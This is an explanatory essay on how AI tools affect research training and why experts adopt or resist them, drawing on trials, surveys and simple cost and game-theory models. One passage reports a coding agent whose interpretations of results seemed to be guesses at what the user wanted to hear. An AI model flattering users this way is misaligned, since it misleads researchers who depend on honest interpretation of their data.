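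Before AI tools, the microbiologist couldn't get clean data without giving somebody this practice, so the teaching was a by-product of the work. If the student needs two weeks and an agent needs an afternoon, having the student do the work now delays the project by nearly two weeks. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) similarly argues that AI can speed up the productive part of such tasks while "short-circuiting their learning function".

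The argument that AI threatens research training runs like this:

1. Trainees learn to judge research partly by doing routine tasks.
2. AI tools can do those tasks faster and more cheaply than trainees.
3. Supervisors and students will therefore hand the tasks to AI.
4. Nothing else in a doctorate will teach the same judgement.
5. Researchers will still need that judgement, if only to check what AI produces.

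If all five are true, the next generation of researchers will supervise tools whose mistakes they can't recognise.

AI companies' usage records show that researchers already hand over a lot of data analysis. The claim that research will still need judgement is also fairly well supported. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that published papers leave out much of what experts know, because experts learned it by doing the work. If people stop doing the work, eventually nobody may be able to evaluate an AI system's surprising result. Whether people can learn judgement another way depends on what universities do. The claim that routine tasks teach judgement gets less scrutiny, probably because the people who make it learned that way themselves.

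### Do routine tasks teach judgement?

The experience of established researchers is weak evidence that routine work teaches research judgement. Almost all of them did routine work, such as data cleaning, as students, so there is no comparison group that skipped it. They also attended seminars, answered referees and argued with supervisors during the same years, and any of these could have taught them more. Students with poor judgement may also have left research, which would make the training look more effective than it was.

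Routine tasks also teach less with repetition. If a student has 40 files to clean, the first five may reveal most of what can go wrong, so the student would miss little by delegating the other 35 to AI.

A statistical example shows what practice can add. Difference-in-differences, the method Azoulay and colleagues used to study the deaths of star scientists, can mislead when groups receive a treatment at different times. Suppose a policy raises exam scores by 1 point in its first year and by 3 points in total by its second. The north of a country adopts it in 2024 and the south in 2025. Between those years the south gains 1 point and the north gains 2, so an analysis that uses the north as the comparison group gives

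$$1 - 2 = -1$$

When two regions adopt a policy at different times, an estimate of its effect can make the policy look harmful even though it helped both, and the code will run without an error. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026), a paper on AI agents in social science, argues that a student who has worked through a case of this kind, known as staggered adoption, by hand can evaluate an agent's code for the method, while one who knows only which command to run cannot. That seems right, but it only supports working through the method carefully once or twice. Running it on another 50 data sets adds much less.

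*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* questions the common argument that AI won't ruin research skills because calculators didn't ruin mathematics. A calculator takes over one narrow procedure, it argues, whereas AI can take over writing, synthesising literature, forming hypotheses and analysing data, which make up most of a doctoral student's training. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* points out that schools kept teaching arithmetic after they adopted calculators. The two points are compatible, but the second matters more for universities because it suggests that students will keep practising research skills only if somebody decides they should.

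### A trial with 52 software engineers

The most direct experimental test of what people learn when AI does the work comes from software engineering. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers. All had written Python, a programming language, at least once a week for more than a year, but none knew Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once.

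Shen and Tamkin randomly gave half of the engineers a chat assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It could see their code and would write a complete, correct solution if they asked. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. The first was to write a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran, and the second was to retrieve a set of records and handle the errors when some were missing. The engineers knew a quiz would follow, but they were told to work as fast as possible.

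None of the engineers could use AI in the 14-question quiz. They had to find errors, explain what pieces of code did and show that they understood the ideas behind Trio. Shen and Tamkin left out questions on writing code to avoid penalising syntax errors, which anyone can fix with a quick search.

The engineers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67%. The gap of 17 percentage points is about a quarter of the higher score, though Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes it as "17% lower". A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.01). It was widest on the debugging questions, which test the skill people most need to check AI-written code.

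The engineers with AI took about 23 minutes on average, compared with 25 for the others, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Several spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

Participants without AI made more mistakes. PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity* reports three errors per participant without AI and one with it. Many of the extra errors involved Trio concepts that came up in the quiz, so Shen and Tamkin think the engineers learned to diagnose faults by fixing their own. This explanation is plausible, but the trial didn't test it separately, which would have required varying how many errors people encountered.

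Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| What they did with AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked it to write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked it one or two questions at first, then had it write all the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
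| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

Weighted by group size, the twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 33%, and the twelve in the last three averaged about 69%, slightly more than the engineers who had no AI. So at least some people were able to learn while using AI. But the engineers chose their own approach, and the ones who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more capable to begin with.

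The two engineers in the last row of the table wrote hardly any code, yet they had the highest scores. If a larger trial confirmed this, it would count against the apprenticeship argument. People might then learn from the effort of understanding code, whoever wrote it, and routine work would be only one way of prompting that effort. Two people are too few to settle this, and the seven who asked only about concepts fit the apprenticeship argument better, since they ran into many errors and resolved them on their own.

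The two groups weren't perfectly matched. Six engineers without AI and three with it got full marks on a preliminary quiz about related programming ideas, although the AI group was quicker at the warm-up task. These differences are probably too small to explain a 17-point gap, and Anthropic had no commercial reason to want this result. A bigger limitation is that the quiz came minutes after a task that took less than 35 minutes, so nobody knows how much either group remembered a month later or how the gap would change with experience. The assistant was also much weaker than the agents of late 2026. Because a good agent leaves its user fewer errors to fix, the same experiment might find a larger loss today.

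### Answers and hints in a Turkish high school

Experiments in schools last longer and include far more people. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) compared three ways of practising mathematics. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey took part in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. One group practised with textbooks and notes, another also had a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third had a version that gave hints but withheld the answer.

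KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than a group using textbooks, but scored 17% worse on a later test without the chatbot. Students with a version that gave hints solved 127% more practice problems than the textbook group and scored about the same on the test.

Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch", and that the safeguards largely prevented the harm. Students using the chatbot with safeguards more than doubled their success in practice, but afterwards they knew no more than classmates who had practised without a chatbot. A supervisor who sees only a student's finished analyses could overestimate what the student has learned, just as a teacher who saw only the practice sheets could.

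### Opposite results in Sierra Leone and Maryland

Two randomised trials from 2026 seem to contradict each other. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports an eight-week trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. Classrooms that used a tutoring feature of Gemini gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.49 standard deviations.

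Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that the university's provost had asked for the study before offering the tutor to all 40,000 students, and that 15 of the 30 instructors were randomly chosen to receive it. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, according to the version of the paper released in October, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*.

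The two trials had little in common apart from an AI tutor:

| | Sierra Leone | Maryland |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Grades 7 and 8, mathematics | Undergraduates in many subjects |
| Who decided when to use AI | Teachers, for half of the mathematics lessons | Each student |
| Uptake | 69% used it for at least 12 hours | About 15% ever used it |
| How the tutor responded | Guiding questions in 76% of its messages, direct solutions in 2% | Direct instruction, unless the instructor changed the setting |
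| Measure of learning | Tests from an outside organisation | Final course grades |

Teachers in Sierra Leone introduced each topic, had pairs of students work on it with Gemini, and then led a class discussion. In Maryland, nearly three-quarters of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work. Only two instructors ended the term with the tool in the mode that guides students towards an answer (Bartanen, 2026, *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*).

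Bartanen, an education professor, also argues that the Maryland result isn't credible as an effect of using the tutor, because hardly anyone used it. The arithmetic supports this. In the full sample of courses, the estimated fall in grades was smaller, at 0.29 standard deviations, and less certain. If all of it came from the 15% who used the tutor, their grades would have had to fall by

$$\frac{0.29}{0.15} \approx 1.9 \text{ standard deviations}$$

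That would put an average student among the bottom 3%. Around 40% of these users had only one session, so a fall that large is hard to believe.

Access could instead have lowered grades because students took the official tutor as permission to use ChatGPT for everything, or because instructors taught or graded differently. Liu and colleagues advise interpreting the results with the wider AI environment in mind. Students with access were also much less active on the course website, with recorded participation 0.90 standard deviations lower. With only 30 instructors, differences between the two groups of teachers could also have affected the results. The study is therefore only weak evidence that using a chatbot does damage, though it is good evidence that adding one to a course doesn't automatically help.

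University students can benefit from AI tools that their instructors design. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) encouraged instructors in applied science and mathematics courses to design AI tools for their own classes, and randomly chose which classes would start at once and which would wait a term. The tools raised scores on exams taken without AI by 0.26 standard deviations when each class counted equally, and by 0.32 when each student did. Most instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before receiving an answer.

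In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) found that American middle school students who used the practice website Khan Academy with an AI tutor gained about as much as others had from the site alone. Nearly all the students tried the tutor, but the typical student sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

The trials with clear gains gave teachers a large role in how students used AI, which is the most plausible explanation for the contrast, although no trial isolated its effect. Li and colleagues couldn't tell which of their instructors' designs worked, and the Sierra Leone trial changed the lesson plan and introduced AI at the same time. In Sierra Leone, students with stronger earlier mathematical skills also gained more. The gain grew by about 0.2 standard deviations for each standard deviation of earlier skill, so a student one standard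 deviation below average gained only about 0.06.

The students in these trials were learning established material that could be tested in an exam. Doctoral students have no known answers to check their research against, and often no teacher who has planned the lessons. They are more like the students in Maryland than those in Sierra Leone in that they largely decide for themselves when to use AI and what to ask.

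### What is known about doctoral students

Studies of doctoral students have so far described their choices and concerns but not measured what they learn. *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* (2026), a study of where PhD researchers set limits on AI, distinguishes between which tasks to delegate and which parts of the thinking to keep. For example, two students might both have an agent write the code for an analysis. If one chooses the comparison group and predicts the result, while the other only asks for "the right test", the first has probably learned more.

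de Freitas, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *A Grey Literature Review of Graduate Students' Research Practices and Skills*, list among their plans for future work a study of whether heavy use of language models changes how students acquire and retain research skills. The question is still open partly because the available data can't answer it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls this the stock–formation gap. Companies' usage records cover huge numbers of people but show them using the skills they already have (the stock). Controlled experiments can show whether people gain new skills (the formation), but only on a small scale. A company's records can show that a student's agent fitted a regression on Tuesday, and they can't show whether the student would notice if it had fitted the wrong one. The paper doesn't claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large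 scale.

Publication records don't help much either. *The uncritical adoption of AI in science is alarming*, a 2026 comment in *Nature*, warns against treating higher publication and citation counts as scientific progress without looking at the quality of the work. These counts are an even worse measure of training, because a student with a good AI agent can publish an analysis they couldn't have done or checked themselves.

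### Remedies and how well anyone has tested them

One proposal is for trainees always to make a first attempt without AI. A student would write an analysis plan, or spend half an hour trying to fix a bug, before opening the agent. Li and colleagues' results are encouraging because most of their instructors did something similar, but those classes also had extra practice questions, role-playing exercises and other tools.

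In the closest direct test, however, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) had 334 university students prepare for an economics exam with a textbook alone, with an AI tutor available from the start, or with a tutor they could use only after reading on their own. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* reports that the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations. *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning* reports that students with unrestricted access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to read first.

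This result shows that delaying access isn't useful in itself, but it doesn't refute the case for first attempts, because reading a chapter is different from trying to solve a problem. People can read something and feel that they understand it when they don't, which they would usually discover by trying to solve a problem. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026, *Making AI Tutoring Productive*) reached a compatible conclusion from a mathematics experiment. Making students continue until they got three answers in a row right didn't by itself improve their scores on a later test. The most promising results came from combining that rule with AI help, although the gains were only marginally significant. They concluded that AI tutoring needs a structure that turns mistakes into chances to learn.

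Staged access extends over a longer period. A laboratory could let students use AI freely for editing from the start, but allow a coding agent only after they had cleaned one data set and completed two analyses by hand. Students would still get the practice that teaches them most, and AI would do the remaining repetitive work. Nobody appears to have tested this in doctoral training. Fischer and colleagues delayed access only within a single period of study, so their result is weak evidence about the effects of a year's delay. Staging would also hold back students who can already program, so a fair scheme would let them qualify for the coding agent on the first day by showing that they have the skills.

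An oral defence of methods requires students to explain how they reached a result and why they rejected the alternatives. The microbiology student might have to say why ten measurements of one culture don't count as ten cultures. Such questions would reveal students who had copied an agent's analysis without understanding it, and students who expect them may ask the agent for explanations as they work. The nearest evidence comes from computer science courses. Shen and Tamkin cite work from 2025 in which interviews and active discussion about students' code improved learning. This gives the method some support, but the work didn't test it with doctoral students who use agents.

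*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* recommends that students run experiments and reproduce known results even when a model has already predicted the outcome. Reproduction has an advantage over other training tasks because students can check their answers against published ones. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* argues that training should focus more on theory because agents can already run regressions and draft literature reviews. Neither paper tests its proposal, and the second could backfire if students need hands-on practice before they can understand the theory.

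*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* argues that simply banning AI, or requiring students to disclose it, would miss the problem. It distinguishes between students who question AI's output, which brings back the difficulty they learn from, and students who copy it. Two students could write identical disclosure statements even if one questioned the output and the other copied it. Some AI products now have modes meant to encourage questioning, such as Claude Code's Learning mode and ChatGPT's Study Mode. In Maryland, 13 of the 15 instructors who had such a mode had it switched off at the end of term, which suggests that offering it as an option won't be enough.

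## When an expert's reluctance is reasonable

Experienced researchers already have the skills that trainees may fail to develop if they use AI, so that risk doesn't explain their own reluctance. They may be prejudiced against the tools or not know what the tools can do. They may also have judged correctly that a tool would make more work for them than it saves. These cases look the same from the outside, because an observer sees only that a professor doesn't use a coding agent.

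### Senior scientists and AI-generated hypotheses

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, asked scientists to judge AI-generated ideas about problems from their own papers. They started with 121,640 preprints (papers that authors post online themselves) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They gave language models each paper's scientific puzzle and background, but not its hypotheses, and asked for new ones. Each author then received five of the new hypotheses and rated how novel, feasible and probable they were, and how willing they would be to pursue them. The study collected 25,139 usable sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

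Senior scientists were less willing to pursue the hypotheses, even when Bao and colleagues compared ones with similar ratings. But highly cited scientists didn't rate the hypotheses less novel, feasible or probable than other scientists did.

| Measure of seniority | Coefficient | Difference in willingness |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly citations, as a percentile within the field | −0.16 | 0.16 points lower for the most cited than for the least cited |
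| Yearly publications, as a percentile within the field | −0.10 | 0.10 points lower for the most productive than for the least productive |
| Natural logarithm of academic age | −0.04 | about 0.07 points lower after 30 years than after 5 |

These differences are small. When a scientist rated one hypothesis a point more probable than another, on a scale from 1 to 9, willingness to pursue it rose by 0.31. The whole gap between the least and most cited scientists is therefore about as large as the effect of a half-point difference in rated probability. James Evans, one of the study's authors, has claimed that older scientists are largely immune to new ideas, but these differences are much too small to show that.

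The effect also comes mostly from social science, which supplied only 9% of the preprints. When Bao and colleagues estimated the effect by discipline, the gap between the least and most cited was 0.51 points in social science, but only about 0.12 in medicine, 0.07 in chemistry and 0.06 in biology. Judging by the published standard errors, chance could explain the three smaller gaps.

Bao and colleagues treat seniority as a source of bias, and prejudice is possible because the scientists knew that AI had written the hypotheses. But a professor with three funded projects and plenty of other ideas could think a hypothesis is probably true and still be unable to take it on. A postdoc looking for a next project has more use for suggestions. They acknowledge that willingness may reflect "personal resources and constraints", but they did not ask how important the hypotheses were. An experienced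 scientist might find an idea new, feasible and likely to be true, but not worth two years' work.

Most importantly, the study didn't compare AI's ideas with unfamiliar ideas from people. If senior scientists are just as reluctant to pursue a stranger's idea, their reluctance has nothing to do with AI. A better study would mix AI-generated hypotheses with ones from human scientists and reveal the source to only a random half of the participants. If senior scientists were prejudiced against AI, learning that a hypothesis came from AI would make them less willing to pursue it, and the drop would be larger than among junior scientists.

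Some wariness of AI's ideas may be justified. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI models' proposals with later papers to test how well the models predict what researchers will work on. When an AI proposal matched no later paper, experts who didn't know its source judged it less feasible and less likely to succeed than human papers that no AI proposal had matched. This comparison favours people, since the human papers describe projects that somebody had finished. But it suggests that an idea's source can be some evidence of its quality.

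Experts who turn down AI's hypotheses may still use AI for other parts of their research. A professor who already has plenty of ideas may be delighted to have an agent analyse the data for one of them.

### Not knowing what the tools can do

Experts can also hold back because nobody has shown them what a tool does. Bianchini and colleagues found in publication records that scientists were more likely to take up AI if they had previously worked with computer scientists, people with AI experience or early-career researchers. They think these collaborators pass on "about-knowledge", simple facts about what a technology can do, without the skill to build or operate it. A chemist can know that a neural network could sort 10,000 spectra, for example, without knowing how the network learns.

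This explanation fits the otherwise puzzling fact that reluctance can disappear in an afternoon. However, scientists who are already curious about AI may seek out colleagues who know about it, so the ties could result from interest as well as cause it.

Even a well-informed critic can miss an important change. The political scientist who wrote *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice* had explored AI for more than a year, mostly to identify what it couldn't do, but hadn't heard of Claude Code until the month before. After trying it, the author called it a "game-changer" that cleaned data and ran regressions better and faster than the author could. But its interpretations of the results were wrong and seemed to be guesses at what the user wanted to hear. The author now had reservations about less of the work, and decided to use agents for tasks that follow rules but not for arguments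 or interpretations.

### Weighing the hours

An expert who knows what a tool can do may still be right not to learn it. Suppose a researcher wants only to save time. Adopting a tool is then worthwhile if

$$(g - e - m)\,T > c$$

Each year, the tool saves *g* hours, but the researcher loses *e* hours finding and fixing its errors and spends *m* hours practising without it to maintain their skills. Learning the tool takes *c* hours, and the researcher will use it for *T* years.

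Take a coding agent that saves 150 hours a year, loses 40 to errors and calls for 20 hours of practice by hand. The net saving is 90 hours a year. If learning to use the agent well takes 200 hours, adoption pays after

$$\frac{200}{150-40-20} \approx 2.2 \text{ years}$$

These numbers are invented, but varying them shows which disagreements matter. If errors take up 100 hours a year instead of 40, the agent takes 6.7 years to break even. If the researcher skips practicing by hand, it takes 1.8 years, so uncertainty about skill loss matters less here than uncertainty about errors.

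The hours saved depend on the researcher's daily work. A professor whose students do most of the analysis might save only 50 hours a year. If errors and practice still took 60 hours a year, the agent would never save the professor time overall, however many years they kept working.

People can easily overestimate the hours saved. In a survey by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, estimated how much AI had improved their work. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher who has AI build an interactive display of the data in an hour may seem to have saved two days, but those days don't count towards *g* if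 the project never needed the display.

The model leaves out effects that can't be measured in hours. A published error can damage a researcher's reputation, which is worse than losing an afternoon. But an agent may also let someone attempt an analysis they couldn't have done otherwise.

### Retirement and chatbots

How much it matters that a researcher will soon retire depends on how long the tool takes to learn. Compare the agent above with a chatbot that takes 5 hours to learn and saves a net 30 hours a year, which is also an invented figure:

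| Years until retirement | Net hours gained from the agent | Net hours gained from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −110 | 25 |
| 2 | −20 | 55 |
| 5 | 250 | 145 |

A professor who will retire in two years can reasonably ignore the agent, but the chatbot pays for itself in two months.

But few tenured professors are that close to retirement. Someone with 15 years left would gain from the agent even if it took 1,300 hours to learn, so retirement can explain only a small part of the gap in agent use between junior and senior researchers. Differences in their daily work probably explain more of it.

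### Waiting for a better tool

*T* can also be short because the tool won't last. If next year's agent works so differently that users have to relearn everything, a 25-year-old has the same one-year horizon as a professor about to retire, and both might do better to wait.

Suppose a better tool will arrive in *w* years, and the researcher will certainly adopt it then. Let *n* be the net hours the present tool saves each year, and *s* the hours of training on the new tool that experience with the old one would save. Starting now is better than waiting if

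$$n\,w + s > c$$

With the agent above and a better one due in a year, *n* is 90, *w* is 1 and *c* is 200. If experience with the old agent saves 50 hours of learning later, starting now gains the researcher 140 hours for 200 hours of effort, so waiting is better. If it saves 150 hours, starting now is better.

The quality of the new version doesn't appear in the formula, because the researcher gets that version whether they start now or wait. "I'll wait, because next year's version will be far better" is therefore an incomplete reason. Waiting makes sense if the new version will come soon and little of today's learning will carry over to it, perhaps because it will be so easy to use that there is hardly anything to learn. Knowledge of particular commands may go out of date within months, but learning how to check an agent's work should last longer.

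New versions can be much better. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to speed up the same AI training script. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The pilot tested only one task, in a kind of programming where AI is especially strong, but it shows how quickly an estimate of *g* can become too low.

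### Do experts know where AI helps?

Experts can apply the cost model only if they can estimate how much time AI saves them. One trial suggests that they may misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large, mature software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, such as fixing bugs, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each one.

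Before starting, the programmers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut the time by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with AI than without it. Outside experts' predictions were even further off, with economists expecting a 39% reduction and machine learning specialists 38%.

The programmers could generally tell which tasks would take longer, but they misjudged how AI would affect the time needed. Their forecasts for tasks done with AI had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times, about the same as for tasks done without it. Becker and colleagues found that the slowdown was larger on tasks the programmers knew well. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

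In this trial, a programmer who refused AI because "I'm faster by myself" would have been right, despite their colleagues' enthusiasm. But the trial used tools from the first half of 2025, so its result is now out of date.

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and included 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. According to METR (2026), the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, though the confidence interval runs from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

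The true savings were probably larger. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part. Lower pay, at $50 an hour instead of $150, may also have put people off. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. The experiment therefore missed many of the cases where AI would have helped most.

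The second experiment also provides some evidence that experts know where AI helps. TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a 6% time saving overall, but 12% on tasks that the programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The overall estimates are so uncertain that this six-point difference could be due to chance. If it is real, experts can pick out suitable tasks even when they misjudge the total benefit, which would support selective delegation.

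Self-reports haven't become much more reliable since. In a METR survey in early 2026, technical workers recalled that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, the period when the trial measured a slowdown. Both results could be right, since the survey and the trial covered different people doing different work. But METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey.

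### Who gains from AI coding?

Experts should lose less time to AI's errors if they are better at spotting them. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this in more than 30 million changes that about 160,000 programmers made to public software projects. They trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python code and tracked its spread from 2019 to the end of 2024. Newcomers to GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for the most experienced programmers.

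Experienced programmers used AI less but seemed to benefit more from it. Daniotti and colleagues compared each American programmer's output in different quarters. Among senior programmers, using AI for 29% of their code, the national average at the end of 2024, was associated with a 6.2% increase in contributions. Early-career programmers showed no statistically significant increase. Senior programmers may have benefited more because they were quicker to interpret AI's code and notice mistakes.

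This evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomised trial. Programmers may use more AI in quarters when they are busy anyway, and the number of contributions doesn't measure their quality. The data also end before coding agents became common.

The results seem to conflict with the slowdown that METR measured, but familiarity with the work may explain the difference. METR's programmers had worked on the same code for years, so AI could add little to what they knew. In Daniotti and colleagues' data, AI use was also associated with trying more new combinations of software libraries, and senior programmers accounted for almost all of that increase. Experts may therefore gain least from AI on their most familiar work and most on related work, where they can recognise mistakes but would be slow to start from scratch. An economist might save little time on a model they have run for ten years,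 but a lot when analysing satellite images for the first time.

Becker and colleagues note that earlier studies mostly found that AI tools helped less experienced workers more than experienced ones. Those studies often used short, self-contained tasks, where a beginner is less likely to accept a bad answer without noticing.

### When a model chooses the experiments

Many experts who let AI write code would still choose the experiments themselves, and until recently they had good reason to. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments, using eight open-ended problems from AI research, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model under test described an experiment, a separate coding agent wrote the code, ran it and reported the results, and the model then decided what to try next. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing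 on one powerful chip.

At least two experts worked on each problem with the same coding agent and limits, but without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. Many of the 24 experts came from leading companies and universities. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt on each problem.

One comparison measured how much computing AI models and human experts needed to reach the same score. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. If an expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a result, the model would typically need about 17. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, including the computing, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

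These problems suited AI in some ways. Every experiment received a quick and reliable score, which most scientists don't get. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' level to 0.54. That drop could be due to chance, and the comparison put the model at a disadvantage because the experts had been able to see their scores.

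The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much scores varied when nothing important had changed, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. A biologist who lets AI choose experiments therefore has good reason to insist on replicates.

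The models also did not choose which problems to work on. None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component, but neither did any of the experts' submissions, so novelty is less of a human advantage than it might seem.

Choosing between research ideas may be harder for AI when no score is available. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six leading models propose small experiments based on seven recent papers about language processing, rank the experiments, and predict which would succeed. A separate program then attempted all 415 experiments. The models' top-ranked experiments were better than random picks, but Kanke couldn't show that they were better than the ones the models had proposed first. Other AI models judged the results, so this is only modest evidence of a weakness.

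### How quickly a reservation goes out of date

Jaffe and Sherburn found that the efficiency of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. At the faster rate, a model that needs four times as much computing as an expert would match the expert's efficiency in six months. So if a scientist tested AI in January and sensibly decided not to let it plan experiments, that decision could be wrong by July.

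The quality of the models' final results, regardless of how much computing they used, improved more slowly, doubling only about every 15 months. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. The two models in the title were among the strongest available in late 2026. Researchers therefore still have good evidence for refusing to hand a whole project to AI. But those who avoid agents because of the 2025 slowdown are relying on evidence about tools that hardly anyone still uses.

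An expert's reservation about AI stays reasonable for longer if it names a task and a reason. The microbiologist can check whether "the agent treats repeated measurements as independent samples" is still true of each new version by using an old data set with a known answer. "AI can't do statistics" was too broad a claim even when it was partly true. Two four-hour tests a year would take eight hours, compared with the 90 hours a year that the expert in the earlier example loses by wrongly avoiding a useful agent, once the learning period is over.

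Experts are well placed to run these tests because they can recognise a wrong answer. They should time the work as well as judge it, since METR's programmers thought they were working faster when they were working more slowly.

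## Career rewards and the pressure to adopt

A researcher can have good reasons to avoid an AI tool and still adopt it because rivals use it. Suppose a postdoc decides that a coding agent isn't worth the time spent checking its code and the lost programming practice. If a competitor uses one and publishes six papers instead of four, and the hiring committee counts papers, the postdoc may lose the job even if they were right about the agent.

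### Two postdocs and one job

Imagine that two equally able postdocs, A and B, compete for one permanent job that each values at 100 points. If both use an agent, or neither does, each has a 50% chance of getting the job. If only one uses an agent, that person writes more papers and has an 80% chance. Using the agent costs 10 points in checking, lost practice and lost enjoyment. These numbers are invented. The table gives A's expected points first and B's second:

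| | B doesn't adopt | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| A doesn't adopt | 50, 50 | 20, 70 |
| A adopts | 70, 20 | 40, 40 |

A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gains 20 points by adopting, whatever the other does, so both adopt and end up with 40 points each. They would have had 50 each if neither had adopted.

More generally, let *V* be the value of the job, *q* the increase in a researcher's chance of getting it by adopting, and *c* the cost of adopting. Let *b* be any benefit that doesn't depend on beating a rival, such as more free time or a better analysis. Adopting pays for each person if *qV* + *b* > *c*. When both adopt, their competitive advantages cancel out, so both gain only if *b* > *c*. They are trapped if

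$$b < c < b + qV$$

In the table, *b* is 0, *c* is 10 and *qV* is 30. If the agent brought each postdoc 15 points of direct benefit, both would adopt and end with 55 points each, up from 50. A better agent that needs less checking could therefore make the race to adopt beneficial instead of harmful.

The example assumes that the number of jobs is fixed, that the committee rewards quantity, and that the postdocs can't agree to hold back. It also leaves out the effects on other people. Whether or not the postdocs gain, patients might benefit from faster research and referees might face more work.

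Journals can produce a similar race by raising their standards. In the model from *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025), AI makes good papers easier to write, so editors ask for more. Researchers then spend the time they saved on longer and more technical papers, and compete for the same number of places in prestigious journals.

### The careers of scientists who use AI

Whether this describes real research depends partly on how much adopters get ahead. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. It excluded computer science and mathematics, where many papers develop AI methods instead of applying them.

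Hao and colleagues trained a language model to identify which papers used AI, based on their titles and abstracts. Experts labelled 1,320 papers to check the model's accuracy. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its flags that were correct with the share of AI papers it found, was 0.875 out of 1. The model identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total.

| Measure | AI users or AI papers | Others |
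|---|---|---|
| Papers per scientist per year | 3.02 times as many | 1 |
| Citations per scientist per year | 4.84 times as many | 1 |
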